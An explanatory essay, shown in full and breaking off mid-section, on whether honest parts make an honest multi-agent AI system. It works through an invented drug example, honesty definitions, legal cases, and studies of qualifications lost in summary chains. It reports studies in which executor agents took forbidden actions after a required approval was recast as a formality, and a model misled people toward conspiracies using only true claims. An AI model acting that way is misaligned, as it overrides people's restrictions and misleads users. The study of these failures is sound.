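# Whether honest components make an honest AI system

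## What it means for a part, and for a whole system, to be honest

Several programs often work together to produce an AI product's answer to a question. One searches, others read and summarize, another writes, and another may check the writing before the user sees it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, uses "AI model" for a single program that turns inputs into outputs, and "system" for an application that combines one or more models with other parts, such as content filters.

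Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, note that Anthropic treats honesty as central to Claude's character, and that some researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by making it honest. Such discussions are usually about one speaker and one audience, but a system contains several models that report to one another, and the user sees only the last report. Whether honest parts produce an honest answer depends on what honesty means for a part and for the whole system.

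Here, a component is any part that takes an input and passes on an output, and a handoff is the passing of an output from one component to the next.

### The example: a research assistant and a drug

One example is an AI research assistant with four kinds of component. These include a lead agent, which is the model that divides up the task and writes the answer, and subagents, which are models that each do one piece of the task and report back. A user asks the assistant whether tarvolin, an invented drug for high blood pressure, is safe for patients with kidney disease.

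| Component | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | A query from the lead agent | A few documents, out of the many it could have returned |
| Reader subagents | One document each, with a question from the lead agent | A short reply or summary |
| Lead agent | The user's question, then the readers' replies | Queries and instructions, then a draft answer |
| Checker | The draft and the readers' replies | Approval, or a rejection that sends the draft back |

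The lead agent never opens a document, and no reader sees another reader's document. The checker compares the draft with the replies without opening the documents. The user sees only the approved answer.

Suppose the search tool returns three documents. The first, a pharmacology paper, reports that healthy kidneys clear nearly all tarvolin from the blood. The second, a laboratory safety report, shows that three times the usual blood level of the drug disturbed heart rhythm. The third describes a trial in which two thousand patients, none with kidney disease, did well on tarvolin. The lead agent asks each reader whether its document reports harm to patients with kidney disease, and each correctly answers no. The lead agent then writes that tarvolin appears safe for patients with kidney disease, since no document reports harm to them. The checker finds support for this in the replies and approves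 it.

Anyone who read the pharmacology paper and the safety report together would worry. Failing kidneys would clear the drug slowly, so it would build up, perhaps to the level that disturbs the heart. No component had both documents. The case is deliberately simple, and a good lead agent would probably have asked a better question. Still, no component had to state anything it believed was false.

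### Honest, truthful and misleading

To be truthful is to say what is in fact true, whatever one believes. To be honest is to say only what one takes to be true, as far as "taking to be true" makes sense for a machine. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give both ideas an exact form. They describe the world with a causal model, which is a diagram of variables and their influences on one another, with probabilities attached. A second model of the same kind stands for the agent's beliefs. Let Y be the matter in question and y the agent's answer. The answer is truthful if and only if Y = y in the world. It is honest if and only if no other value of Y looks more probable to the agent:

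Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here o is everything the agent observes before it answers, and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world.

Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess. An agent that thinks tarvolin is 51 percent likely to be safe, and replies "safe" without expressing any doubt, counts as honest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a question could also be read as a request for a probability, in which case the definition of honesty would have to change.

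Friedl and colleagues illustrate the gap between honesty and truth with a football referee who relies on his linesmen. The linesmen are right 99 times in 100, but this time they wrongly report a player offside, and the referee repeats the call. Another referee mistakenly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and he overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest but wrong. The first lacked accurate information, while the second had it but rejected it because of a false belief about his colleagues. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent's observations are enough to determine the true value and its capability exceeds a certain threshold.

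The lead agent in the tarvolin case fails the condition about information because each handoff limits what the next component can know. It sees only three replies of "no", and however intelligent it is, it can't infer a finding about heart rhythm from them. Greater capability would help only if it led the agent to ask for more information.

To lie is to say what one believes to be false, but a speaker can also use true statements to mislead a reasonable listener into a false belief. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example from Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

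Language models can also do this. In one experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model had to argue for conspiracy theories while making only true claims. It still raised people's belief in them somewhat, though it was much less effective than a model that argued against them. It seems to have worked by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Persuaders that are free to lie rarely mislead with true statements alone. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. The experiment with true claims is the better guide to a system of honest parts, because honest parts do not tell outright lies. However, the model in that experiment was trying to persuade people, unlike the research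 assistant.

### Honesty as a reason for trust

Mary passes the best-guess test, but most people would still call her dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues build their account around cases like hers. On their view, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together, and dishonest to the extent that it gives objective reasons for distrust. Reasons are objective if a well-informed and well-meaning bystander would count them, whether or not the person has noticed them. A successful deception is therefore dishonest even though the victim still trusts the deceiver.

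They argue that cooperating in conversation means following the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. A speaker should say as much as the exchange needs and no more, say only what she believes and has evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Mary breaks the first maxim by saying too little. They also add a maxim, Consideration, under which a speaker should not assert something if she has reason to believe that the listener, given his stakes and her evidence, would not rely on it.

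Honesty in this sense comes in degrees. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when he met persecutors who asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed past them. Because he misled them without lying, he was less honest than he could have been but more honest than a liar.

Honesty also depends on the listener. Moritz wants to meet his friends Bella and Kin at 16.30, but he tells them 16.15 because Bella is always a quarter of an hour late. Kin has discussed this with Moritz and understands him to mean 16.30, so Moritz is being honest with Kin but not with Bella.

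A handoff can have this effect without anyone planning it. When a reader replies "no harm reported", the lead agent can tell that the reply covers only one document and one narrow point, because it wrote the question. A user who sees the same words will probably think they cover the medical literature.

### Three standards for the whole

A property composes if a system has it whenever all its components have it. Being free of nuts composes, because a meal contains no nuts if none of its dishes do. Being low in salt does not, because five dishes with a little salt in each can add up to a high-salt meal. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this definition to AI agents and proves that safety does not compose, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

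For honesty, the result depends on what one asks of the whole. There are at least three candidates:

- On the part-by-part standard, a system is honest if no component asserts what it takes to be false.
- On the pooled-information standard, a system is honest if its answer agrees with what the information held across its components supports.
- On the audience standard, a system is honest if its answer does not lead a reasonable user to a belief that information inside the system tells against.

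Under the part-by-part standard, honest components always make an honest system, but only because the standard defines a system as honest when its components are. The tarvolin system passes. A developer may like this standard because it requires only testing each model for honesty. But a system can meet the standard and still leave a user with a dangerous belief.

The standard is also harder to apply than it looks. A search tool passes by default because it asserts nothing. Judging whether a model is honest requires finding out what it takes to be true, and Song and colleagues call honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into that.

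The tarvolin answer fails the pooled-information standard because the pharmacology paper and the safety report together are evidence against it. Yet each component meets the same standard on its own. Each reader's reply agrees with its document, the lead agent's draft agrees with the three replies, and the checker's approval agrees with both the draft and the replies. This counterexample shows that a system can fail to be honest in this sense even when all its components are.

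Courts sometimes judge organizations this way. U.S. courts have occasionally treated a corporation as knowing everything its employees collectively know, even when no single employee knows all of it. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) traces the doctrine to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Without it, according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, managers could split their staff into units that don't share information, so that nobody ever had full knowledge of an illegal act.

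It is hard to say how much pooling to demand. Joining two findings about one drug is a small step. But a system's ten thousand documents may together contain the evidence for a discovery no one has made, and it would be odd to call the system dishonest for missing it. Some limit is needed, perhaps what a competent person with all the documents would notice, and people will disagree about where it falls.

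Suppose instead that the lead agent writes only that none of the three documents reports harm to patients with kidney disease. This is true and consistent with all the information the system holds, so it meets the pooled-information standard. But a worried patient will still read it as reassurance, and the system holds information that undermines that reassurance, so the answer fails the audience standard. Again, no component fails the audience standard with its own audience. The readers did not mislead the lead agent about their documents, and the lead agent had received no evidence against the belief it gave the user. An answer that fails the pooled-information standard will usually also fail the audience standard, because users tend to believe what they read.

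The audience standard comes closest to what a user wants from an answer, but it is hard to apply. The result depends heavily on who the reasonable user is. A pharmacologist, for example, would immediately ask how the body clears the drug. Judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category in the persuasion experiments mentioned above. This held for both human and model judges, whose agreement scores were 0.36 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

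Neither of these two standards strictly requires honest parts. A reader might invent a finding that the checker then rejects, though whether checkers can do this reliably is a separate question. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the tarvolin system and still disagree about whether it was honest, because one is judging the parts and the other is judging the answer. Much of the dispute about honest parts and honest wholes is of this kind.

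### Can there be dishonesty without a deceiver?

Someone might accept all this but deny that it has anything to do with honesty. No part of the tarvolin system was trying to deceive the user, so its wrong answer would usually be called a mistake.

English judges have taken this view of people. *Armstrong v. Strain*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1952, resembles the tarvolin case. A couple bought a bungalow after an estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it, which was untrue because the building had a history of settlement. Skinner spoke in good faith. The owner, Strain, knew facts that falsified the statement, but he had not authorized it and did not know that Skinner was making it. The buyers argued that principal and agent are one in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's words together made a fraud. The court rejected this argument because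 there was "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent" that would produce dishonesty.

The trial judge in *Armstrong v Strain*, Patrick Devlin, had explained why. He distinguished a fact that a man once heard and has stored somewhere in his brain from one he is fully conscious of. Stored knowledge is enough under the pooled-information standard, but deceit requires conscious knowledge.

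The question arose again in the High Court case *Veranova Bidco LP v Johnson Matthey PLC* (2026), a dispute over the sale of a health business. The judge held that a company is dishonest only if at least one individual is, and that innocent states of mind cannot be combined into a dishonest one. She also accepted that no clear authority settled the question, and gave permission to appeal, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate dishonesty* (2026).

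Definitions of deception in AI research mostly support the objector too. The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) includes true statements and strategic omissions, but only if the deceiver intentionally causes the other party's decision and does not itself believe the falsehood. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention, but it does require that the false belief serve the system's objectives, and the tarvolin system gains nothing from its user's error.

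One reply is that honesty requires some care as well as good faith. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine Norma, who forms her beliefs carefully and knows that she is occasionally wrong. She has read the weather report and believes that it will not rain. Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, asks her about the weather. If Norma flatly tells him that it will stay dry, without considering the danger to him if she is wrong, she does not intend to deceive him, but she is negligently misleading and less than fully honest. Similarly, Owain Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 of "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognize as likely to be false.

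The lead agent's position is worse than Norma's. When it wrote "appears to be safe", it could tell that it had opened no document and had asked one narrow question, and the user's question had made it plain that patients' health was at stake.

The reply from negligence has limits, some of which come from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' own account. They reserve "dishonesty in speech" for an intentional failure to cooperate, so a negligent speaker falls short of full honesty without being dishonest. They also judge a speaker by what the speaker had reason to believe. A general who promises her king victory on the word of an oracle is honest with him, provided she believes he would want to rely on oracles too. If the readers had sent long, careful and reassuring reports with no sign of a gap, it would be hard to accuse the lead agent even of negligence.

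Somebody, however, decided that the readers would work separately and that the lead agent would see their replies but no documents. In an article he wrote before becoming a judge, which counsel read out in *Armstrong*, Devlin distinguished a "fraudulent division" of knowledge from an "innocent division". An owner who keeps his agent ignorant, hoping the agent will say something the owner knows is false, is liable even if the agent is sincere. A developer who had the readers leave out side effects to sell more tarvolin would be in the same position as that owner. Every component could be honest, and the deceiver would be the developer, who is outside the system.

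Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reach a similar result with the story of Cooper, a detective who has to pass a flat-earth society's lie detector test. He takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe the earth is flat. His statements to the society are sincere, but they are part of a dishonest act that began before he took the pill.

Most developers, unlike Cooper, divide the work to save time or money, with no wish to mislead anyone. But if such a developer learns from tests or complaints that the division produces falsely reassuring answers, and leaves it as it is, it is hard to keep calling the division innocent.

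People can also agree in advance on whether knowledge should be pooled. Macfarlanes contrasts *Veranova* with another English case of 2026, *Synthos*, in which the court did pool the knowledge of several individuals, partly because the contract deemed their knowledge to be the company's. Similarly, a developer that promised answers consistent with everything its system had read would have accepted the pooled-information standard, and could hardly defend a false answer later by arguing that each component was honest.

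The objection is partly right. If the division was innocent, the developer had learned of no problem, and no component had reason for doubt, then there is nobody whom the label "dishonest system" could accuse. But "merely mistaken" understates the fault. A forecaster can read the evidence well and still get the weather wrong, whereas the tarvolin system contained evidence against its own answer, a fault somebody can find and repair. The courts' caution also applies poorly here, because a finding of fraud brands a person as wicked, while a finding that a system's answers conflict with its documents need not condemn anyone.

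Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also raise a more radical doubt by tying honesty to trust. Trust, unlike mere reliance, makes sense only towards something one can aptly treat as a person. People rely on an alarm clock but do not feel betrayed when it fails. If the research assistant is only a tool, it is neither honest nor dishonest. This does little to help the objector, because the same is then true of the models inside the assistant. The pooled-information and audience standards apply unchanged to the remaining question of reliability.

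## How qualifications and doubts are lost along a chain of summaries

The tarvolin answer was wrong because no component processed two of the documents together. A system can also misreport a single document if several components summarize it in turn. The summaries tend to drop qualifications, which are the conditions, exceptions and expressions of doubt attached to a claim.

### How faithful summaries can end in a false one

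Suppose the research assistant now handles long documents in stages. One subagent summarizes the trial report. Another shortens that summary for a digest of several trials, a third shortens the digest for the lead agent, and the lead agent writes one line of its answer from that. Each has a word limit and sees only the text from the stage before.

| Stage | Word limit | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report | None | Tarvolin lowered blood pressure and caused few side effects over twelve weeks. The trial excluded patients with kidney disease, in whom we suspect the drug may build up. |
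| First subagent | 20 | Tarvolin lowered blood pressure with few side effects over twelve weeks; the trial excluded patients with kidney disease. |
| Second subagent | 15 | In patients without kidney disease, tarvolin lowered blood pressure with few side effects. |
| Third subagent | 10 | Tarvolin lowered patients' blood pressure with few side effects. |
| Lead agent | 10 | Tarvolin lowers blood pressure and has few side effects. |

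Researchers generally call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it. Each line meets that standard, or nearly does, when checked against the line above. The first subagent left out a suspicion, which is reasonable when twenty words also have to cover the results. The second turned the exclusion into a description of who took part. The third dropped that description because the results looked more important. The lead agent saw no sign of an exception, so putting the result in the present tense was ordinary paraphrase. But its sentence overstates what the trial report supports, because the investigators had excluded the patients they were worried about.

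This can happen because the test checks what a summary contains but not what it leaves out. An omission changes how the next component understands the remaining words, since a reader who sees no exception usually assumes there is none. The test also compares only neighbouring texts, so small differences can add up unnoticed, just as each patch on a colour chart can look the same as the one beside it while the two ends are plainly different.

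Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, describes a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and passes only 50 to 100 tokens of it to the main agent (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic recommends this for tasks with clear criteria for what to extract. Looking up an order has such criteria, but summarizing medical findings often doesn't, because which of their limitations matter depends on who is asking.

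### Why later steps cannot restore what is missing

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the problem exact. Let Y be what the user wants to know, C the original document, M₁ the first summary, M₂ the summary of that summary, and so on:

Y → C → M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The mutual information I(Y; M) measures how much seeing M reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. The inequality is then

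I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M₁) ≥ I(Y; M₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; Mₙ)

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that the document and its first summary jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y; C) + I(Y; M₁ | C) = I(Y; M₁) + I(Y; C | M₁)

The term I(Y; M₁ | C) is zero, because someone who has the document learns nothing more about Y from a summary of it. So I(Y; C) equals I(Y; M₁) plus I(Y; C | M₁), the information about Y that the summary lost, which cannot be negative. The same argument applies to each later link.

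Suppose one trial excluded patients with kidney disease, and another included them and found no harm. If the reports of both trials lead to the same ten-word summary, no later component can tell which report the summary came from, however intelligent the component is. A model that knows some medicine could still guess, and add that trials often exclude such patients. But it would add the same remark in both cases, so readers couldn't learn from it whether this trial excluded these patients.

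Agents can avoid this loss by going back to the source, as when the lead agent reads the trial report as well as the digest. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this on six models from two providers, in a setting where agents worked out rules for themselves and handed them to a successor. Summarizing summaries caused most of the loss, and writing each summary from the original record removed it.

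This favours linking every claim to the passage behind it. A link helps only if some component opens it, but opening every link would bring back the reading that summaries were meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to open the passages behind the few claims that reach the final answer. This works only if the system has kept those passages. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes agent software that trims a tool's results to a size limit before any model reads them, and later discards the older part of a worker's conversation.

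Another possible fix is to use fewer handoffs. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues for this from the same inequality. A single model with the whole context could write any message that one agent would have sent to another, then do what the recipient would have done with it. The best possible single agent therefore does at least as well as the best possible team.

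Real models are not the best possible ones, so the argument needs two conditions, which *PACE* (2026) sets out. Both designs must have the same total reasoning budget, and the single model must not get worse as its context grows. A model given hundreds of pages may well fail the second condition. The inequality limits how much information is available, but a model may not use all of it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can have difficulty using even complete messages.

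People show a similar pattern. Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, had crowd workers successively shorten the abstracts of medical papers, each working from the previous person's summary. Other workers cut the original abstract straight to the final length. Errors accumulated with each step, but when the intermediate summaries were good, the final texts were less distorted than those shortened in one step. Removing a handoff therefore helps when the remaining components can handle the longer text, but can otherwise increase distortion.

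### How fast qualifications disappear

A simple calculation shows how small losses add up. Suppose a document attaches eight qualifications to its main claim, and each has a probability of 0.9 of surviving any one handoff, independently of the others. The chance that a given qualification survives five handoffs is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

and the chance that all eight do is

(0.9⁵)⁸ = 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

If a report with eight qualifications is summarized five times in succession, and each summary independently keeps each qualification 90 percent of the time, the final version will contain between four and five of them on average. All eight will survive the first summary only 43 percent of the time, and they will survive all five about once in 68 attempts. For all eight to have an even chance of surviving five summaries, each summary would need to keep each qualification about 98.3 percent of the time.

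A summarizer that keeps nine out of ten qualifications would probably look good in a test of a single handoff. Whether a lost qualification matters depends on the user's question. The kidney exclusion is irrelevant to a user with healthy kidneys, but it is the most important fact in the document for the user who asked about kidney disease.

It is convenient to assume that each qualification is kept or dropped independently, but this describes summarizing poorly. If summarizers kept or dropped all eight qualifications together, the full set would survive five handoffs with probability 0.59, rather than the 0.015 that independence gives. If a length limit left room for only six, the full set would never survive, even though each qualification might have a three in four chance of being included.

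Some qualifications may also survive better than others. Suppose four always survive and the other four survive each handoff with probability 0.8. The average survival rate over the first handoff is still 0.9, but after five handoffs each of the other four has only a 0.33 chance of remaining. This may be worse for the user than random loss, because the same kinds of doubt disappear every time, and an answer that still has four caveats looks careful.

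### Which qualifications go first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured this with 36 short invented scenarios from areas such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each scenario contained facts that the next agent needed for its task, such as times and names, and "boundary markers", phrases that govern how others may use or rely on a fact. One model wrote a handoff, and a second scored each item 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The scoring model agreed with human labels on 92 percent of a 100-item sample.

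Without a strict limit, markers survived fairly well, with average scores of 0.95 for GPT-5-mini and 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the handoff had to be one sentence of at most 25 words, those scores fell to 0.69 and 0.58, while the scores for task facts stayed at 0.97 or above. Two other models showed the same pattern. Under the limit, between a quarter and two fifths of the markers disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the task facts did.

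The scores under the 25-word limit varied greatly with the kind of marker:

| Kind of marker | Example | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosure | "do not include in the final report" | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Limit on audience | "for the coordinator only" | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hedge | "not confirmed" | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Attribution to a source | "Alex told me this privately" | 0.29 | 0.08 |

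Wang and colleagues studied leaks of private information, but the lower half of the table matters more for honesty. The markers with the worst scores, attributions and hedges, help a reader judge how far to believe a claim by showing who made it and how sure they were. The scenarios contained only fourteen hedges and ten attributions, so the scores are rough, but their order was the same for both models.

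Other studies also find that expressions of doubt are easily lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing the transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational hedges, such as spoken hesitations, and left formal ones relatively more prominent. *SciZoom* (2026) compared research abstracts on machine learning and language processing from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent rarer, while assertive words such as "prove" hardly changed. This is only a correlation, and researchers' own habits may have changed over the same years.

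A test by Wang and colleagues did not support the idea that models keep what they treat as the task and discard what they treat as background. When the researchers relabelled the same markers from "context" to "instructions", the scores moved by about 0.07 at most, in either direction.

They also ran a chain of three handoffs on twelve of the scenarios. When each agent received the whole previous handoff, markers declined modestly, possibly by chance. When each agent recalled only part of it, the average score fell between the first and third handoffs by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek. The number of handoffs therefore seems to matter less than how much each one omits, which conflicts with the calculation's constant 0.9 for every handoff.

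An obvious repair is to give qualifications a fixed place in the handoff. Wang and colleagues tried this on 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by other researchers. The average marker score was 0.28 for short free-text summaries, 0.47 for free text with no length limit, 0.73 for a form with typed fields and 0.79 for a template with separate sections. Part of this gain probably came from length, because the typed forms were longer than the originals. On the team's own scenarios, typed fields were no better than free text for GPT-5-mini and only slightly better for DeepSeek.

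The contents of a field also have to be correct. In another test, a downstream agent received sensitive facts along with a field listing who was allowed to see each one. When the researchers filled in the field correctly by hand, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 attempts each. Errors in 5 percent of the entries led to two or three leaks, and errors in 30 percent led to eleven to fifteen. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked 44 times out of 48, which was about as bad as having no marker at all.

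Precise wording also helps. GPT-5-mini leaked information in 35 of 48 attempts when it was marked "use discretion", but only twice when it was plainly described as confidential. Precise expressions of doubt may likewise work better than vague ones, though this experiment did not test them. "Interpret with caution" gives the next component little to act on, whereas "no patient had kidney disease" identifies a group the finding does not cover. Developers also cannot count on later agents to supply a missing marker, since agents added a restriction in only three of 40 handoffs from unmarked sources.

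### Restrictions that survive only as remarks

A summary can keep a qualification but make it sound less binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which some condition forbade an action. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor, but the security review required beforehand is missing. A reviewer model detects this, another model writes the handoff, and a third, the executor, acts on the handoff without seeing the full policy. One handoff still mentioned the approval, but described it as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

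In all 1,296 such episodes, the reviewer had correctly spotted the restriction. When the researchers passed it on directly, it always kept its force and the executor never chose a forbidden action. After several simulated stages of compression, the restriction lost its force in 97.2 percent of episodes, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 31.9 percent. When the handoff left approval for someone downstream to decide, those figures were 76.7 and 60.8 percent, respectively.

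These numbers need care because many of the handoffs were not honest summaries. Calling a required approval a formality misstates it, and the experiment applied pressure through deadlines and apparent agreement among colleagues. A smaller comparison, with 48 episodes for each procedure, comes closer to ordinary summarizing. After a light summary with one stage, the restriction lost its force in a quarter of cases, and no forbidden actions followed. After a normal handoff with two simulated stages, the restriction lost its force in every case, and forbidden actions followed in 54.2 percent. The format changed along with the number of stages, so the second stage may not have caused the difference. The executor was also instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which must have raised the number of forbidden actions.

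The results also varied widely by model. Averaged over all conditions, restrictions lost their force in 70.4 percent of episodes with one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16.2 percent with Qwen3.5-397B. In a smaller set of episodes with other models, the rate was 2.9 percent for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also tested a repair that restored four fields: a label saying that work must stop, the missing condition, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. They gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executors. Without repair, the executors recognized the restriction in 6.2 percent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent. With all four fields restored, they recognized it in 99.2 percent and never chose a forbidden action. Most of the gain in recognition depended on the stop label. With only the other three fields restored,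 recognition reached 40.6 percent.

A medical finding could carry similar fields stating which patients it covers, which it doesn't, and what a later writer must not conclude from it. But here too, the researchers supplied the correct contents themselves. A working system would need a component to extract this information from the source, and that component can make mistakes.

When the researchers left the same handoffs unchanged but told the executor to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent. That low rate can hide the damage still in the handoffs, which a later component without that instruction would inherit.

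### Drift without a length limit

Rewording introduces errors even when the text doesn't have to be shortened. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 450 documents of 100 to 200 words, split equally among book summaries, film scripts and news. To measure factual accuracy, they had a stronger model split each new version into single claims and check them against the original. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after the lorry's load of slabs wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock.

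Accuracy declined very slowly in chains that went through French and several times faster in chains that went through Thai. In chains that mixed languages and models, it declined about as fast as when the weaker of the two main models worked alone through Thai. After ten rounds, the mixed chains had accuracy scores between 0.05 and 0.08, where 1 would mean that the original supported every claim.

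These figures are weak evidence about today's research assistants, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, very few by current standards, and reports are not normally translated through Thai ten times. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, in which they told the models to rephrase 30 news articles while keeping the full meaning. Accuracy still declined steadily over 100 rounds. In translation, tighter instructions reduced the losses, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held. In an earlier study, from 2024, Jérémy Perez and colleagues also passed text repeatedly through language models, but they tracked properties such as toxicity and length, not factual accuracy.

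Instructions can also make a chain look more reliable than it would otherwise be. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that simulate societies with language models, repeated a telephone game in which fifteen agents passed on a message in their own words. The original instructions included the phrase "as accurately as possible". Without it, the messages drifted from their original meaning significantly faster. They drifted about as fast as in a third group told to be as inaccurate as possible, although the difference between these two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079).

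Asking for accuracy is worthwhile, but tests of a chain given that request show little about a chain without it. The measure was also coarse. It compared the overall similarity of two texts, so dropping "in patients without kidney disease" from a sentence about tarvolin would barely change the score.

Quoting a source verbatim prevents rewording but not omission. Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries made of sentences lifted from the original distorted its meaning less than summaries in new words. But a subagent could still quote the trial report's first sentence exactly and leave out the second. Quotation works best when the component has to quote the qualification along with the claim, though this takes up space that the summary was supposed to save.

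### Confidence laundering

The losses described so far all involve doubts that somebody wrote down, but other doubts are never recorded because the handoff has no place for them. A search tool accepts a query, a database form accepts a value, and a lead agent may ask a reader for only an answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain choice passes through such an interface and then appears certain.

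One example is an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is about 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is nearly a tie. The maximum for three options is 1.585 bits. The interface passes on the most probable query but not the entropy, so the search tool receives the same words in both cases.

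In symbols, let π be the agent's probabilities and Φ(π) the option it passes on. If Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), then for any method g of judging reliability from that option alone,

g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

A later component must therefore give the firm choice and the near-tie the same score. This is the same obstacle that arises in a chain of summaries, but here it occurs at a single handoff. In practice, the later component often has other evidence, such as the search results, and may detect that they provide little support. It could also send the first model the same question several times to see whether the answers vary.

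Doubts can be lost even when no component is dishonest. A query is not an assertion. If the three options were answers, the agent would pass the best-guess test of Friedl and colleagues by giving the first one, even though it thinks that answer has only a 36 percent chance of being right. A lead agent that receives only the answer has no reason to hedge, so the user reads it as a confident statement.

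Shi and colleagues tested how much doubt different handoffs preserve. They gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, a web search tool and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The model answered each question twenty times. If its answers had several different meanings, the researchers labelled the question uncertain. They then trained predictors to recover this label from what a later component might receive. Each score in the table is the chance that a predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

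| What the next component receives | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a confidence number | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures make the weaker methods look better than they are. About 79 percent of the questions were uncertain by the strict threshold that the researchers report. If the test used the same threshold, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written description. The dataset's difficulty labels did not help predict uncertainty, because the model was uncertain about 78 percent of the easy questions and 77 percent of the hard ones.

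Shi and colleagues propose sending part of the model's internal state along with its answer. They call this latent uncertainty and see it as an addition to written doubts and confidence numbers. The test supports the idea that the internal state holds information about doubt that the answer lacks, but it is less clear that sending it would make a system more honest. The main comparison used one small model and measured whether a predictor could detect doubt, not whether a lead agent would then write a better answer. In a separate comparison across several models, later components were less overconfident when they received some signal of uncertainty.

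The proposal also requires access to the models' internals and a receiving model that can use them, which rules out many systems that combine models from different companies. People cannot read an internal state, so Shi and colleagues suggest pairing it with a readable summary where someone needs to inspect it. A written statement of doubt preserved less in the test, but it works between any two models and a user can read it, as long as the next summarizer doesn't cut it.

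## How a selective search turns true statements into a misleading answer

A research agent reads only a handful of the documents that bear on a question, so most are left out before any summarizing begins. If that handful differs systematically from the rest, the answer will mislead even if every component correctly reports what it read.

### How an early finding steers the search

Research agents usually search in rounds. The agent writes a query, and the search tool returns a ranked list of documents. The agent picks one to read or hand to a subagent, then writes a new query based on what it has found. After each round, it decides whether it has enough information to stop.

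The first document an agent reads can affect every later step of its search. Suppose a user asks whether tarvolin damages the liver, and the first document describes patients whose livers it damaged. The agent might next search for "tarvolin liver injury mechanism". The top results will mostly be papers that assume the drug causes injury and try to explain how. The agent may then pass over a dull paper on long-term tolerability that followed thousands of patients whose livers stayed healthy. After two more reports of damage, the agent considers the question settled and stops. If the first document had described healthy livers, the same agent might have reached the opposite answer with equal confidence.

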